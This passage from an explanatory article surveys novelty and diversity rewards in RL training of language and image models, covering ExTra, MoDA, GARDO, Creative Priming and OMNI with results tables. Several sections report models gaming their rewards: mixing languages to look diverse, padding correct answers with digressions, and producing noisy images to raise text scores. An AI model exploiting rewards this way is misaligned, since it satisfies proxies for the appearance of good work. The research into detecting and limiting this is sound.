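The order matters when every answer in a group is correct. Suppose five of six correct solutions have a bonus of 0.01 and the other has 0.02. If GRPO normalises these rewards, the more novel solution gets an advantage of 2.24 and the others get −0.45, as if it were the only correct solution of the six. DIVER's cap can't prevent this, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. With ExTra, the advantages are 0.02 and 0.01 when the bonus has a weight of 1.

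ExTra also restarts hard problems from promising partial solutions. With both the novelty bonus and the restarts, a model with 1.7 billion parameters solved 52.0% of problems in one attempt and 73.2% with 16 attempts, up from 47.1% and 66.4% with ordinary GRPO. The novelty bonus alone achieved 51.1% and 70.6%, so it accounts for most of the gain. The researchers then varied the weight of the bonus while keeping the restarts.

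| Weight of the novelty bonus | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| 0.5 | 48.2% | 68.2% |
| 1 | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 41.6% | 60.9% |

Even with the correctness condition, too large a bonus gave worse results than no bonus. Measuring novelty with four-word sequences instead of embeddings lowered the one-attempt result by only 1 point but the 16-attempt result by 5. The researchers suspect that the simpler measure rewarded paraphrases of the same solution. These ablations didn't test the correctness condition, so DIVER's experiment remains the better evidence for it.

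A response can reach the correct final answer and still contain useless text. The digressions that earned extra reward under DQO came after correct answers, so requiring a correct answer would not have prevented that reward. Some evidence suggests that DIVER avoided this problem. A language model ranked solutions for relevance, efficiency, completeness and logic, and placed DIVER's first in 76.4% of cases.

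### Quality thresholds without a correct answer

Stories and recommendations have no answer key, so a reward model usually has to judge their quality. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, which trains a language model to answer each prompt in six numbered roles, with instructions as simple as "You are role 1". A response's diversity score $d$ is its distance from the most similar of the other five. The reward is

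$$r = \lambda_q\,r_{\text{quality}} + \lambda_d\,g\,d + \text{penalties}$$

where $\lambda_q$ and $\lambda_d$ are weights, and $g$ is 1 if the response reaches a quality threshold and 0 otherwise. The penalties apply to excessive length, the wrong language, and faulty formatting, including any mention of the role.

Each prompt has its own threshold. Before training, the researchers score five responses from the original model and set

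$$\tau = s_{\min} + \alpha\,(s_{\max} - \bar s)$$

Here $s_{\min}$, $s_{\max}$ and $\bar s$ are the lowest, highest and average scores, and $\alpha$ controls the strictness. If the scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the threshold is 3.5. A prompt that the original model handled badly gets a lower threshold, so the gate doesn't reject every response to it.

On four open-ended benchmarks, MoDA raised the average distance between an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's responses from 0.16 to 0.42. The most varied competing method reached 0.31. Average accuracy on seven general benchmarks rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, but about 8.7 of those 10.3 points came from two multiple-choice tests, so the average overstates how broadly the model improved.

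The researchers removed parts of the reward to see which ones prevented reward hacking. Rewarding only diversity gave the most varied responses, but accuracy collapsed when the model answered in its roles. When they used weighted sums instead, a diversity weight of 1 increased diversity modestly, while weights of 10 and 100 increased it greatly but reduced accuracy in the roles. The gate, which rewards diversity only when the output is also good, allowed more diversity with less loss of accuracy.

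The gate alone wasn't enough to preserve quality. Without the language penalty, the model sometimes mixed languages, which made its responses look more diverse, and quality fell. Quality could also fall with the full reward. When Qwen3 could reason before answering, MoDA increased the distance between its *NoveltyBench* responses from 0.26 to 0.80, but their quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

Such a gate may still let through poor answers, as an example in the paper shows. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in top book lists, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA's six roles gave six different titles, including *The Great Gatsby* but also *The Night Fire*, a Michael Connelly crime novel that is unlikely to appear often in such lists. Four of the six titles contain the word "night". The paper presents this as conceptual diversity, but some of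 the variety seems to come from answering the question less well.

The same difficulty arises with image generators, because their rewards usually measure only part of what makes an image good. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to put legible text in its images. Ordinary GRPO raised text accuracy from 0.58 to 0.93 but produced noisy images with blurred backgrounds.

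GARDO multiplies an image's advantage by its distance from the most similar image in the group, measured with DINOv3 embeddings. It does this only for images with above-average rewards, so a bad image gains nothing by being unusual. The researchers describe this as amplification, but cosine distances between images of the same prompt are usually below 1, so multiplying mostly reduces the advantage of good images that resemble others. They chose multiplication over an added bonus to avoid balancing the scales of the two scores.

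GARDO also compares the main reward with scores from two other reward models. If an image's main reward is far higher than those scores, GARDO penalises the generator for moving away from a reference version of itself. The penalty applies to only about 10% of images. The table shows results from a separate task, which rewarded the generator for following instructions about the number, position and attributes of objects. HPSv3 is a model of human preferences that was not used in training.

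| Version | Instruction score | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GARDO without diversity weighting | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| Full GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

Diversity weighting raised both diversity and the HPSv3 score, which suggests that the extra variety wasn't just visual noise. But HPSv3 remained below its level before training, so GARDO reduced the damage from reward hacking without eliminating it. The paper lists five "unseen" quality metrics, but GARDO uses two of them, Aesthetic and ImageReward, to select which images to penalise. The other three are better tests of whether the generator exploited its reward.

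### Training the instructions instead of the answers

Rewarding a particular answer makes that answer more common, which works against novelty even if the answer was good and new. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) calls this the creative paradox. Its solution is to leave the answering model unchanged and train a second model to write it a short text, called a primer, for each prompt.

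The primer's reward multiplies six measures. Three concern the responses it leads to:

- their average creativity, which is each response's distance from a set of reference responses multiplied by a quality score
- how much they differ from each other
- how much they differ from the responses that other primers produce

The other three concern the primer itself. An LLM judge rates the primer on criteria such as faithfulness to the prompt, and two diversity measures discourage the primer model from writing the same text repeatedly, either for one prompt or across several.

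The reward includes distance from the reference responses because responses can spread out in every direction around the usual answer while all staying close to it. Multiplying the measures rewards proportional improvement, so raising one from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the reward as much as raising another from 0.4 to 0.8. Training may therefore concentrate on whichever measure is easiest to double.

The researchers generated 64 responses to each *NoveltyBench* prompt and counted those that were novel, good and different from each other. Priming produced 22.8 on average, compared with 16.4 and 7.6 for two methods that trained the answering model directly. Those methods rewarded quality and diversity but not distance from reference responses, so the count somewhat favours priming. The results from four commercial models that were not used in training are stronger evidence. With primers, these models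 gave 4.5 to 10 times as many distinct responses, and quality rose by 0.5% to 4.6%.

### A language model's view of what is interesting

All these methods still need someone to choose a formula for novelty. Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue in *OMNI* that interestingness is hard to capture in any fixed formula because of Goodhart's law. Once a system optimises a hand-written definition, it finds cases that satisfy the definition without interesting anyone, such as the noisy television. People can often recognise something interesting without being able to define it, and language models have learned from a huge amount of writing about what people find interesting or boring.

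OMNI uses a language model to choose practice tasks for an agent in a simulated world. It first uses learning progress to find tasks that the agent can currently learn. Many of these are trivial variations, such as collecting three pieces of wood after learning to collect two. Given the tasks the agent already does well, the language model judges which others would be interestingly different, and the agent practises those more often. In the paper's experiments, this worked better than choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone.

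Goodhart's law also applies when a language model labels what is interesting. OMNI limits the pressure on those labels because it rewards the agent for completing tasks rather than for being labeled interesting. A generator trained directly on the labels would have far more opportunity to find outputs that the model wrongly labels interesting.

### When the quality test is wrong

Adding a quality score gives a generator a second target to exploit. In GARDO's example of legible text in ugly images, the quality proxy failed without any novelty reward. A novelty bonus strengthens the incentive to exploit the quality score, because a strange output that wrongly passes the quality test earns both rewards. Language models are also unreliable judges of quality. Saakyan and colleagues found that they often miss awkward phrases.

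A gate can also reject good work because it is unfamiliar. Suppose a judge passes 90% of familiar outputs but only 60% of equally good new ones. In the invented batch of 1,000 outputs from the first section, a novelty threshold of 0.40 accepted 42 of the 50 new outputs and 151 of the 950 variants. If the judge's errors are independent of the novelty score, adding the gate leaves about 25 new outputs and 136 variants, which lowers the share of new outputs among those accepted from 22% to 16%. Lowering the novelty threshold can't recover the 20 of the 50 new outputs that the judge rejects.

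Even a perfect answer checker rejects an original approach that ends in an arithmetic mistake. Minimal criteria in novelty search can also exclude useful intermediate steps. On the hardest problems, a model may produce no correct answers, and the novelty bonus then gives it nothing to learn from. ExTra tries to address this by restarting from the partial solution that the model wrote with the least uncertainty, averaging uncertainty over similar ones to reduce noise.

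Low uncertainty is only a weak sign of promise. Among partial solutions to the same problem, the rank correlation between uncertainty and later success had an absolute value of 0.23. Favouring low uncertainty also favours the reasoning most predictable to the model. Without the novelty bonus, restarts raised the share of problems solved in one attempt by 0.9 percentage points but lowered the share solved in 16 attempts by 1.2 points, so they seem to have narrowed the search.

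Training can make bias in the quality test harder to detect. If the generator is rarely rewarded for an unfamiliar style, it uses that style less, and later batches contain fewer examples of what the test rejects. Researchers can check for the bias early in training by asking people to read a random sample of outputs that scored high for novelty but failed the quality test. If readers like many of them, the test is rejecting work that the novelty reward was meant to encourage.
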